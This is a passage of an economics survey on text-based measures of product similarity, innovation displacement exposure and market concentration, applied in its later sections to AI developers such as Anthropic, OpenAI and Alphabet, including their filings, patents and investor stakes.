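Estimating how many customers would leave if a firm raised its prices normally takes detailed data on prices and quantities, which exist for only a handful of industries. Similarity scores do not measure this substitution, but Pellegrino (2023), in *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly*, uses the Hoberg-Phillips scores to estimate it for every pair of listed US companies.

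In his model, buyers value a product as a bundle of characteristics, and each extra unit of a characteristic is worth less to them than the last. If two products share many characteristics, selling more of one reduces what buyers will pay for the other. For each extra unit that firm *j* sells, the price that firm *i* can charge changes by

−α × similarity(*i*, *j*)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight buyers give to characteristics that products can share, as opposed to those unique to one product. If α is 0.1 and two firms have a similarity score of 0.5, each additional unit from one firm lowers the other's price by 0.05 in the model's units.

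The effects of all rivals add up. Let *b* be what buyers would pay for the first unit of a product if no other products existed, and let *c* be the cost of making one more unit. Multiply each rival's output by α and by its similarity score, and call the total *d*. The firm's profit margin per unit is then

(*b* − *c* − *d*) / 2

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, a firm whose products resemble no other firm's earns a margin of 3. If *d* is 2, the margin falls to 2. *d* is much like total similarity, but it gives more weight to rivals with larger sales.

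Pellegrino reports that his estimates of substitution between firms almost perfectly matched those other economists had made from detailed data on the same pairs. This is better evidence than a match with industry groups would be, because it tests the link between the words in product descriptions and buyers' behaviour. However, the comparison covers only a sample of pairs, and researchers tend to study markets with well-defined products.

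The model suggests that large US companies have gained market power. Between 1996 and 2019, their oligopoly profits rose from about 15.5 to 22.7 per cent of the total surplus, which is the combined benefit companies and their customers get from trading. This was partly because the typical firm came to face much less competition from similar products. The published version, Pellegrino (2025), uses data for 1995 to 2021 and estimates that consumers' share of the surplus is almost three times companies' profits.

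This method assumes that products with similar descriptions are substitutes. Makers of printers and makers of ink probably describe their products in many of the same words, but the products are complements, since cheaper printers help to sell ink. The model allows for complements only as a side effect of how the network is arranged. In the three-firm example, if the toymaker raises its price, some of its customers switch to the entertainment group. The group's products also offer them films and cartoons, so they buy less from the film studio, even though the studio has nothing in common with the toymaker.

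The model also gives every pair of firms the same α, so it cannot capture how much more easily customers switch in some markets than in others. For example, two banks with identical descriptions are poor substitutes for a customer who finds moving an account too much trouble. For AI models, it is also hard to decide what "similar" should mean.

### One set of patents, two opposite trends

The Hoberg-Phillips scores and Pellegrino's estimates depend on counting the words firms share. An alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* that the two methods can disagree even about the direction of a trend.

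One study compared the claims, which define what the inventor owns, in more than 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023. It calculated the average similarity between patents from the same year. With an embedding model called GTE, similarity fell by about 1.5 standard deviations from its nineteenth-century peak to its low around 1999. Between 1900 and 2000 alone, it fell by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations with GTE and two other embedding models. With TF-IDF, a standard word-counting method that gives more weight to rare words, similarity rose by about 1.5 standard deviations.

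To decide which to believe, Ganguli and colleagues tested each method on three tasks:

- **Identical inventions.** The US Patent Office used to open a case called an interference when two applicants independently claimed the same invention. Among 96,580 pairs of applications, 322 were in such disputes, and a good method should give those pairs the highest scores.
- **Human judgement.** People looked at two pairs of patents from 1850 to 1975 and said which pair was more alike.
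- **Official categories.** Patents that the Patent Office puts in the same class should be more similar than patents in different classes.

The results for the four leading candidates are below. Higher is better in every column, but only the last has a familiar benchmark, the 0.5 that random guessing would score.

| Method | Identical inventions | Human judgement | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE (embedding) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
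| PaECTER (embedding) | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| S-BERT (embedding) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| TF-IDF (word counts) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

TF-IDF, which counts words, came last on every task but still did better than chance, so a researcher who had tested it alone would have concluded that it worked. Ganguli and colleagues preferred GTE mainly because its results for old patents best matched human judgments, which matters for a trend that starts in 1836.

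They explain the failure of word counting with the example of a nineteenth-century patent for a "velocipede" and a modern one for a "bicycle", which describe much the same machine but may share no important words. This problem arises when comparing patents from different centuries, so it doesn't explain the rising trend, which was measured by comparing patents only with others from the same year. Their other finding, that TF-IDF picks up the language of the period, is a more likely explanation. If patent lawyers came to write in an increasingly uniform style, patents would share more words even as the inventions became less alike.

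None of the three tasks tests a trend directly, so the best support for the embeddings comes from records of patent interferences, which involve no text analysis. Ganguli and colleagues collected these records going back to 1838. Between 1864 and 1901, 2.71 per cent of patents were involved in an interference. The rate fell to 1.43 per cent in 1950–1962, 0.30 per cent in 1980–1994 and 0.05 per cent in 1998–2014. Lawyers have probably become better at drafting claims that avoid a clash, which would exaggerate the decline, but it is hard to believe that this explains a drop of more than fiftyfold.

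The trend in similarity since 1999 is less certain, even with well-tested embeddings. GTE and PaECTER show similarity recovering somewhat, while S-BERT shows it continuing to fall. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the recovery to companies that file many near-identical patents, and it shrinks when they include only one patent per company or inventor each year. But this correction made little difference when they identified companies from a database of listed firms instead.

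This should also lower our confidence in trends from the product network. Hoberg and Phillips do not use TF-IDF in their main version, and they analyze company reports rather than patents, so their method may not have the same flaw. But their comparisons with managers' statements mostly show that the network can distinguish close rivals from distant ones at a given time. TF-IDF can also do that to some extent, yet it gets the long-run trend in patents wrong. Pellegrino's finding that firms face fewer close substitutes than in the 1990s would be more convincing if somebody reproduced it with embeddings.

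### Why inventors spread out

Ganguli and colleagues propose an explanation for the growing distance between inventions. As knowledge accumulates, reaching the frontier of a field takes more training, larger teams and better equipment. An inventor who has paid those costs needs more customers to recover them, and can gain customers by working on ideas less similar to those of other inventors. In their model, isolated inventors charge higher prices and invest more in each idea. The data fit this fairly well, since patents with fewer close neighbours tend to come from larger teams and to be worth more on the stock market.

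Isolation also makes it harder for inventors to learn from distant colleagues and for users to adapt ideas developed for other purposes. This may help explain the well-known fall in research productivity, which is the economy's productivity growth divided by its spending on R&D. From 1948 to 2015, US spending on R&D grew by 4.0 per cent a year while productivity growth fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by about 5.6 per cent a year, and an estimated 42 per cent of that fall came from inventors spreading out. The estimate ranges from 33 to 55 per cent, depending on an uncertain assumption about how quickly the cost of reaching the frontier rises.

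The breakdown makes the result look less striking. Ganguli and colleagues attribute 2.36 of the 5.6 percentage points to spreading out. Of this, 1.33 points come from growth in the number of inventors, 0.92 from each inventor spending more per idea, and only 0.11 from the direct drag on productivity growth, which includes weaker learning between inventors. They count the growing number of inventors as part of spreading out because, in their model, the distance between inventors affects how much room there is for new ones. Without that component, spreading out would account for about 18 per cent of the 5.6 points.

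### More similar does not mean less innovative

The patent record doesn't support, as a general rule, the idea that growing similarity is a sign of stagnation, with firms copying each other because they have run out of ideas. American inventions became less alike over the twentieth century, yet research productivity fell in the second half.

Similarity can also rise while firms are innovating more. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, the US Supreme Court weakened many software and business-method patents. Phillips and his co-authors found that the products of small firms exposed to the ruling became more similar to competitors' products, and that these firms responded by spending more on R&D. The defence firms that converged on surveillance after 2001 were also trying to meet new demand.

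A rise in similarity may therefore mean that rivals are rushing into a promising market or that they can't think of anything new, and the score could be the same in both cases. Similarity may still help forecast which leaders will lose their place if combined with evidence about the quality of rivals' inventions.

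## Can text about rivals' inventions predict displacement, including among AI developers?

Patents and annual reports can help predict which firms will lose business to other firms' inventions. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of text into a score called innovation displacement exposure. A firm's exposure is high when other companies have recently patented valuable inventions that resemble the technology described in the firm's annual reports. The latest version, from May 2026, covers listed US companies between 1997 and 2019.

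Product similarity shows who competes with whom, and exposure adds whether a competitor has just invented something better. Exposure should also give some warning before leaders fall, whereas a displacement rate counts them only afterward. However, Kakhbod and colleagues use "displacement" for any loss of business to other firms' inventions. They did not test whether leaders drop out of their industry's top four, so their results are only indirect evidence about the displacement rate.

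### Better products and costlier methods

In their model, other firms' inventions can hurt a firm through two channels. In the product channel, a rival improves its product and customers switch to it. The percentage change in the firm's profit is

−(θ − 1) × the sum, over all rivals, of (market share × percentage improvement in quality)

θ, which is greater than 1, measures how readily customers switch. If θ is 3 and a rival with a fifth of the market improves its product by 5 per cent, the firm's profit falls by 2 × 0.2 × 5, or 2 per cent. If the rival had a fiftieth of the market, the same improvement would lower the firm's profit by only 0.2 per cent. The formula therefore gives little weight to newcomers, even those about to grow quickly.

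The process channel concerns how a firm makes its products. For example, traditional steel mills and "mini-mills" both sell rolled steel, but traditional mills smelt iron ore while mini-mills melt scrap. When other firms get better at a method, they hire more of the specialists who work with it. This raises the specialists' pay, and so raises costs at every firm that depends on them. The increase hurts a firm less if its competitors use the same method, because their costs rise too.

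A firm can therefore suffer from inventions by companies that will never compete for its customers. For instance, if a carmaker's progress with neural networks leads it to hire more machine-learning researchers, an AI developer may have to pay its own researchers more.

### From patents and reports to a score

Kakhbod and colleagues calculate exposure in five steps:

1. Collect the patents that each firm received over the past five years, and have a language model (GPT-4o-mini) summarise them.
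2. Have the same model summarise the technology in each firm's annual reports from those years. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then writes two separate summaries, one of the technology the firm uses internally and one of the technology it sells.
3. Turn each set of summaries into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
4. Calculate the similarity score between the firm's technology and every other firm's patents.
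5. Multiply each similarity score by the value of the other firm's patents, relative to that firm's size, and add up the results.

For firm *i*, the formula is

exposure(*i*) = Σ similarity(patents of *j*, technology of *i*) × (value of *j*'s patents / *j*'s total assets)

where the sum covers every other firm *j* that has patents, whatever its industry. Using the summary of internal technology gives process exposure, and using the summary of what the firm sells gives product exposure. The main results use a composite that gives the two equal weight.

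The patent values, like those in Olmstead-Rumsey's study, come from how the owner's share price moves when the patent office grants a patent. Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Noah Stoffman published the method in 2017. If a $10 billion company's shares gain 0.2 per cent more than expected on news of a grant, investors seem to value the patent at about $20 million. Other news also moves share prices, so the estimate for any single patent is rough, but much of the error should average out over thousands of patents. The method measures what a patent is worth to its owner's shareholders, which may differ a lot from its scientific merit.

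Dividing by total assets can make a small company count for more than a large one whose patents are worth more. Suppose a small company has assets of $1 billion and patents worth $100 million, while a large one has assets of $50 billion and patents worth $1 billion. Their weights are 0.10 and 0.02. If both sets of patents have a similarity of 0.6 to a firm's technology, the small company adds 0.06 to the firm's exposure, five times the 0.012 that the large one adds.

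### What exposure predicts

The data contain 67,050 exposure scores, each for one firm in one year. Kakhbod and colleagues compared firms in the same industry and adjusted for conditions in the wider sector each year, the firm's size and profits, the value of its own inventions, and sales growth at firms with similar products. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with profits about 10 per cent lower after one year, and 25 per cent lower after five years, than they would otherwise have been. The paper reports these as differences in logarithmic profit growth of 10.6 and 29.0 per cent.

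Sales, jobs and investment also fell. Market share, the measure closest to displacement, was 31.8 per cent lower after five years, again in logarithms.

The headline numbers exaggerate the differences between typical competitors, because they use a standard deviation measured across all firms and years. Within the same sector and year, the middle half of firms have scores that span only about 0.23 standard deviations. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top predicts profit growth about 2.4 per cent lower after one year and 6.7 per cent lower after five. That is still substantial compared with average profit growth of 15.3 per cent over five years.

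The lower profits of firms with high exposure may not all be due to rivals' inventions. These firms tend to be in markets where similar firms' sales are growing slowly (the raw correlation is −0.63), and a stagnant market would reduce profits anyway. Kakhbod and colleagues adjusted for this, but one measure of sales growth probably doesn't capture everything about a declining market.

Firms with higher exposure later wrote more in their annual reports about scarce specialists and the risk of their products becoming obsolete. This suggests that managers had noticed the competitive threat, or at least that their lawyers thought it worth disclosing.

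Total similarity, which measures how many close competitors a firm has, did not predict profit growth by itself, but exposure did more harm to firms with many close competitors. At average total similarity, one standard deviation more exposure lowered profit growth over five years by 33.2 per cent. The effect was about 4 percentage points larger for a firm whose total similarity was one standard deviation above average. Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that such firms are less able to protect their profits by raising prices. Similarity therefore seems to help forecast a firm's losses when we also know what other firms have invented.

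Kakhbod and colleagues found no link between an industry's exposure and its later productivity growth, either among listed firms or in official data that include private ones. But growth in revenue per worker differed more between firms in more exposed industries. The one-year gap between fast-growing firms (at the 90th percentile) and slow-growing ones (at the 10th) was 0.57 wider, in logarithms, in the most exposed industry than in the least exposed. Inventions seem to have moved business from some firms to others without raising the industry's average productivity. The benefits might take more than five years to appear, or go to customers in other industries, but the result is another reason not to treat displacement as a measure of progress.

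### Kodak, Ford and Tesla

Kodak is the classic case of displacement. Its film business collapsed when digital cameras arrived, and it went bankrupt in 2012. Its exposure was around the 81st percentile among consumer-goods companies in 1997–2000 and in the high 80s by 2009–2012.

Ford's exposure rose from about the 39th percentile of the car industry in 1997–2000 to the 68th in 2017–2019, as batteries, power electronics and software became more important to making cars. Tesla, which caused much of that change, was only at the 39th percentile in 2017–2019.

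Good examples are easy to pick once the outcomes are known, and two other companies in the paper fit less well. Procter & Gamble's exposure was between about the 81st and the 90th percentile in four separate periods, as high as Kodak's, but the company has had no comparable collapse. Exposure for Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was below its industry's median in every period reported, yet its share of the Ethernet switch market fell from about 62 per cent in 2013 to 55 per cent in 2017. Kakhbod and colleagues count Cisco as support for their measure, but a low score while a firm is losing market share looks more like a case the measure missed.

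Hindsight might also have affected the scores. The language models that summarised Kodak's reports from the 1990s were trained on later texts about its decline, and could have emphasised the technology that failed. Kakhbod and colleagues tested for this by using older scores to predict the same outcomes. Scores from three or five years earlier predicted profits much less well, and the researchers would expect the opposite if the summaries contained knowledge of the future. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because hindsight could have affected the summaries of a firm's last years the most.

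### Two channels, almost one measure

Process exposure and product exposure have a correlation of 0.99, so they are interchangeable for most purposes. The correlation falls but remains high, at 0.82, after subtracting the average for each industry and year.

A likely reason the process and product scores move together is that both sum the same patents with the same values. If the total value of patents doubles from one year to the next, both scores roughly double for every firm, whatever its annual report contains. Similar wording in the two summaries is a less likely reason, and at most a partial one, since typically a fifth or less of the words appeared in both summaries at Microsoft, and less than a tenth at Coca-Cola.

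This makes it hard to tell whether better products or costlier methods caused the harm. The difference between the two scores was not detectably related to profits. Firms with relatively more process exposure reduced their physical and intangible capital slightly faster, as the model predicts, but this effect was tiny compared with that of overall exposure.

The distinction would be even harder to draw for AI developers, because they use their existing products to develop new ones. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A better coding model from a rival would compete with Claude, Anthropic's model, and also be a better production method than the one Anthropic uses.

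### Knowledge that goes out of date

Ma, in *Technological Obsolescence*, measures how quickly the knowledge behind a firm's inventions is ageing. He counts how often other inventors cite all the earlier patents that the firm's own patents have cited. If those earlier patents received 1,000 citations in 2003 and 900 in 2005, the firm's obsolescence over those two years is 10 per cent. If citations had risen, obsolescence would be negative, a sign that the firm was working on technology of growing interest.

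Ma's measure of obsolescence averages 4 to 7 per cent a year. Obsolescence one standard deviation higher is associated, on average, with profit growth 2.9 percentage points lower over five years. This is a tenth of the effect Kakhbod and colleagues report for exposure, but much of the difference arises because the two scores vary by different amounts. More than 60 per cent of the variation in obsolescence is between firms in the same industry and year, whereas exposure varies little between such firms.

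When Kakhbod and colleagues included both measures in the same calculation, exposure predicted profits about as well as before, while the estimate for Ma's measure shrank towards zero. Exposure also covers more firms, because Ma's measure works only for firms that patent, which make up about 30 per cent of Kakhbod and colleagues' sample.

The two lines of research have produced conflicting evidence on how quickly investors recognise the threat from rivals' inventions. Ma found that shares in firms with high obsolescence later underperformed others by about 7 per cent a year, apparently because investors and analysts were slow to notice the decline. But in an earlier version of the exposure paper, Kogan, Li and Papanikolaou (2025) found that more exposed firms had higher risk-adjusted returns in the following year, perhaps because investors recognised the danger and demanded compensation for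 it. This matters because the exposure measure values patents by how share prices react on the day of the grant, which will understate the value of an important invention if investors take months to understand it.

### When several industries change at once

Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips (2026), in *New Technology Sectoral Disruptions*, study inventions that change several related industries together. They look for periods when inventors in different industries suddenly move in the same direction. For a pair of industries, the score is

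average of the 12 monthly similarity scores − similarity score of the whole year's patents

Suppose two industries receive the same number of patents every month. They work on unrelated technologies for nine months, then both switch entirely to the same new one for the last three. Their similarity is 0 in the first nine months and 1 in the last three, so the monthly average is 0.25. The similarity of their patents over the whole year is 0.10, and the score is the monthly average minus this number, or 0.15. If one industry had worked on the new technology in the first three months and the other in the last three, the monthly average would have been 0 and the score −0.10.

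In this simple case, the score is positive only near the start of a shared change. Once both industries have worked on the new technology for nine of the past 12 months, the score is −0.15. An industry's overall score is the sum of its scores with the three industries whose patents are most similar to its own, with more weight given to industries with higher stock market values.

Across 70 years of data, small listed firms did better than large ones after such disruptions. They increased R&D and capital spending in the first year, made more acquisitions in the second and grew sales faster by the third. Large firms cut R&D, grew more slowly and lost value relative to their assets. Caskurlu and colleagues suggest that large firms find it costly to adapt and have existing profits to protect. They cite Netflix, which adapted to streaming better than cable and satellite companies such as Comcast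 and Dish. This pattern looks like the reverse of the process in Olmstead-Rumsey's model, where challengers give up when large leaps become rare.

Caskurlu and colleagues name the recent expansion of AI as one of these shared shifts. It might hurt the largest technology companies, although it is not obvious which firms count as small. OpenAI is young and unlisted, with few existing profits to protect and plenty to compete for, yet CBS News, in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, put its value at $852 billion in June 2026.

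Investors were slow to react here too, with share prices responding only two to six months after the disruption was visible in patents. Company insiders started buying more shares only after a year. Small firms also came to rely more on trade secrets, so the later work of the inventors who gain most from a disruption may be the hardest to find in patents.

### Which AI developers file annual reports?

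To calculate exposure for AI developers, we would need their annual reports, patents and share prices. Alphabet, Google's parent company (listed since 2004), and Meta (listed since 2012) publish annual reports. Each report covers the whole company, so Alphabet's includes the technology behind Gemini alongside search advertising, YouTube and self-driving cars.

Anthropic has published a prospectus but no annual report. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and it listed on Nasdaq in November. Its first annual report should follow in early 2027. The prospectus describes the business in detail and could substitute for an annual report, but it is only one document, and the method normally uses five years of them. Anthropic is listed there under industry code 7372, for packaged software, which is far too broad to identify its rivals.

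About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks, including the usual warnings about competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This claim is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, but companies have a legal reason to mention every serious risk in a prospectus, so we should not read too much into any one warning.

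In June 2026 OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus, which outsiders cannot read, and had not decided when to list, as Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. By late October observers expected it to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's filing.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX listed in June 2026, so it too has a prospectus and should file its first annual report in 2027. Its filings cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. A summary of them would probably place SpaceX close to aerospace patents, and a rival's advance in language models might hardly change its score.

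The Chinese developers are harder still to include. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in the United States, but as foreign companies they file Form 20-F instead of the 10-K that Kakhbod and colleagues use. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and report under that exchange's rules. Both kinds of report contain information similar to a 10-K's, and Kakhbod and colleagues suggest extending their method to other countries, but researchers would have to check that differences in reporting style do not distort the scores. DeepSeek is privately held and has published technical papers and model weights but no annual reports.

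Even a full set of reports would reveal only part of the technology. In their review *Natural Language Processing and Innovation Research*, Bergeaud, Jaffe and Papanikolaou (2025) point out that new technologies do not typically appear in company reports, and that when they do, big improvements are hard to tell from marginal ones. For example, a developer can tell investors that its model is good at coding without explaining how it was trained.

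### Patents and trade secrets

Outsiders can't tell what share of frontier work AI developers patent, because they can't count the work that is kept secret. The available evidence suggests that much of the important work is not patented. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as one reason. A patent would have required OpenAI to publish how an invention works.

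Some important AI inventions do have patents. Google received a US patent in 2019 on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. But Google's researchers had described the transformer in a paper two years earlier, and other developers built businesses with it. A patent on an important invention therefore may not show who will profit from it. Kakhbod and colleagues acknowledge that their measure excludes trade secrets, unpatented business models and inventions by unlisted firms, which together cover much of the AI industry.

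Patents also appear too late. The US patent office generally publishes an application 18 months after the inventor files it. Exposure counts only granted patents, and the grant often comes even later. Leads at the frontier are now so short that a developer could gain one with a new training method and lose it before anyone could read the patent.

These problems are worse for AI than for medical devices or machinery, where companies patent heavily and products last for years. In those industries, exposure may be a useful warning of displacement. Among AI developers, it would mostly detect slower changes, such as improvements in chips, robotics or data centres, and would depend on which companies choose to patent.

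### What the share prices measure

Share prices provide the weights in the exposure formula. When Kakhbod and colleagues counted every innovator equally instead, the estimated effect on profits after five years fell to roughly 40 per cent of its original size. An unweighted score could be calculated for AI developers, but it would probably be a much weaker predictor.

Alphabet and Meta have long price histories, but their share prices mostly reflect other businesses. If AI models make up 5 per cent of the value of a $1 trillion company, a patent that raises the value of that part by 1 per cent is worth $500 million but raises the share price by only 0.05 per cent. An ordinary daily movement of 1 per cent is 20 times as large, so the patent's effect would be almost impossible to detect. SpaceX has the same problem, and it has only half a year of share prices.

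Anthropic is the closest to a pure AI developer on the US stock market, but its shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December. Even if they had traded for longer, the formula would give its patents little weight. Mowshowitz puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion. With assets of at least that much, patents worth $1 billion would have a weight below 0.008, and raising more money would lower the weight further even if the inventions stayed the same.

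The developers also have financial ties to one another. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing power to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. The website The State of AI cites reports that Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic. If Anthropic invents something that takes customers from Gemini, Alphabet may lose sales of its own model but gain as an investor and supplier. Alphabet's share price could therefore move either way, and we could not infer from it how the two models compete.

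OpenAI has no public share price. Investors value it when it raises money, but these valuations come too rarely to show how investors reacted to a particular patent.

### Who could be scored today?

The formula requires different information about the firm at risk and the firms that threaten it. To calculate Alphabet's exposure, we need a description of Alphabet's technology, and patents and share prices for all other firms. A developer can therefore be missing from the calculations as a firm at risk, as a threat to other firms, or as both.

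| Developer | Description of its technology | Share price | Could it have an exposure score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Annual reports since its 2004 listing | Mostly reflects other businesses | Yes, for the whole company |
| Meta | Annual reports since its 2012 listing | Mostly reflects other businesses | Yes, for the whole company |
| Anthropic | Prospectus only | Since November 2026 | A provisional one |
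| xAI | SpaceX's prospectus | SpaceX's, since June 2026 | A provisional one for SpaceX |
| Alibaba, Baidu | Form 20-F | Mostly reflects other businesses | With an adapted method |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Hong Kong filings | Since January 2026 | With an adapted method |
| OpenAI | No public filing | None | No |
| DeepSeek | No annual report | None | No |

Only Alphabet and Meta could have scores comparable with those in the original study. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so their profits could hold up for years after their models had fallen behind. A study of these two alone might suggest that losing the lead in AI does little harm, even though the harm would fall mainly on developers that sell little besides AI.

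Leaving out private rivals may cause a bigger error. OpenAI and DeepSeek would add nothing to Alphabet's score, because neither has a share price that could be used to value its patents. A listed drug company with valuable patents would raise it, because the sum covers listed innovators in every industry and even distant technologies usually have some similarity. Alphabet would therefore look safer than it is from the private developers that may threaten it most. Once OpenAI lists, Alphabet's score could rise simply because OpenAI had entered the data.

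A version for AI could replace patents with research papers and the technical reports that accompany new models. These appear much sooner, and unlisted developers publish them too. Researchers would need a substitute for share prices, perhaps how widely customers adopt each model, and would then have to test whether the new score predicted later losses of market share. But developers choose what to publish, so DeepSeek, which describes its methods in some detail, might look like a greater threat than a rival that had made a larger advance and kept it secret.

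## How concentrated is AI development, and how often do its leaders change?

Calculating concentration indices and displacement rates takes much less information than calculating exposure scores. Anyone who knows each developer's share of some total can do it, even for companies that publish no accounts. But the results depend heavily on what we count and how we group it. AI looks like it has about 20 equal competitors if we count the models each developer releases, but only two if we group the same models by country.

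### What the index counts

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for many stages of the AI supply chain, from mineral refining to finished models. The index for developers is about 490 when based on their shares of the frontier models released in 2025, and 1,149 when based on their shares of tokens on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. The largest developer had 19 per cent of tokens that day, and no other developer reached 16 per cent. The index for cloud providers, which rent out the computers that run the models, is 1,410. All three figures are below 1,800, the US regulators' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

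Downloads give a similar result for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can copy. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. They counted one download per user per day. Their main results also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

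Among models created in the year to August 2025, a group called lmstudio-community had 16.4 per cent of downloads, DeepSeek 9.6 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6 per cent. Based on the ten largest shares, the index is between about 460 and 570, depending on how many developers split the rest. But lmstudio-community repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently. Crediting its downloads to the original developers would change the ranking and might well raise the index.

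| Basis of the shares | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Downloads of new open models, by developer, year to August 2025 | 460–570 | 18–22 |
| OpenRouter tokens, by developer, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud revenue, by provider, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier models released in 2023, by country | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier models released in January–July 2026, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 |

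Counting releases does not measure a developer's size, because a flagship with hundreds of millions of users counts the same as an experiment that nobody adopts. If ten developers released ten models each, the index would be 1,000, even if one of them earned 90 per cent of the revenue. Some developers also release more models than others. By mid-2025 Google and Qwen had each released more than 50, more than any other developer, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet Qwen never had more than about a tenth of OpenRouter's tokens. Akimitsu's sample includes 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, and most of them cannot have been among the most capable available.

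The index is much higher when calculated from revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026) and OpenAI had $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). If all other developers had earned a combined $10 billion, split among many small firms, the index would be about 2,820. They would need to earn more than $19 billion to bring it below 1,800, and Google's share of that would be large enough to raise the index again. The market is therefore probably highly concentrated by revenue, which weakens Akimitsu's conclusion that models are among the least concentrated stages of the chain.

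The country index for 2026 covers only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The figure for 2025, the last full year, is more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, which implies an index between 4,040 and 4,150, still clearly above the 2,977 of 2023.

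Chinese open models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers for 33 per cent. The two countries' shares of Hugging Face downloads were much closer, at 17.1 per cent for China and 15.8 per cent for the United States in the year to August 2025. More than half of those downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and international online groups, which Longpre and colleagues did not assign to any country.

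Concentration is higher among the suppliers of chips and materials. Three firms make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, giving a concentration index of 4,174. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors (index 8,100), and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips (10,000). China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium (9,804). Akimitsu points out that gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price would hardly matter, but losing the supply would. A shortage at any one of these stages could hold back every developer at once.

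### Who counts as a separate firm?

A concentration index treats each developer as independent, but several developers share investors, and some of those investors sell competing models. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports the staff's findings.

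According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in AI developers, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases consultation rights or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services. The cloud companies could also see confidential information, including their partners' finances and customers' usage, which might help them build rival models. The staff did not say whether any of this was illegal, but warned that the contracts could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider.

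The information the FTC collected from the companies ends in September 2024, and the links have grown since. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $33 billion (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Some investors now back both leading start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its listing.

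| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Main link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% in October 2025, since diluted | bought shares in November 2026 | cloud provider, own models |
| Amazon | about 5% | 14.6% | cloud provider, own models |
| Google | – | 13.4% | cloud provider, own models |
| SoftBank | about 13% | – | investor |
| Nvidia | about 3.5% from its 2026 investment | bought shares in November 2026 | chip maker |

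The figures for OpenAI are less certain because it has no public prospectus. The figure for Microsoft's stake comes from a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), and the figure for Amazon's from Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. SoftBank's appears in 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), which also values OpenAI at $852 billion after a $122 billion funding round. Investors in that round therefore received about 14 per cent of the company, so Microsoft's stake would have fallen from about 27 per cent to about 23 per cent if it bought none of the new shares.

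Counting Google and Anthropic as one firm would raise the concentration index substantially. Together they had more than half of OpenRouter's tokens until September 2025. If each had a quarter, merging them would add 2 × 25 × 25, or 1,250 points, to the index.

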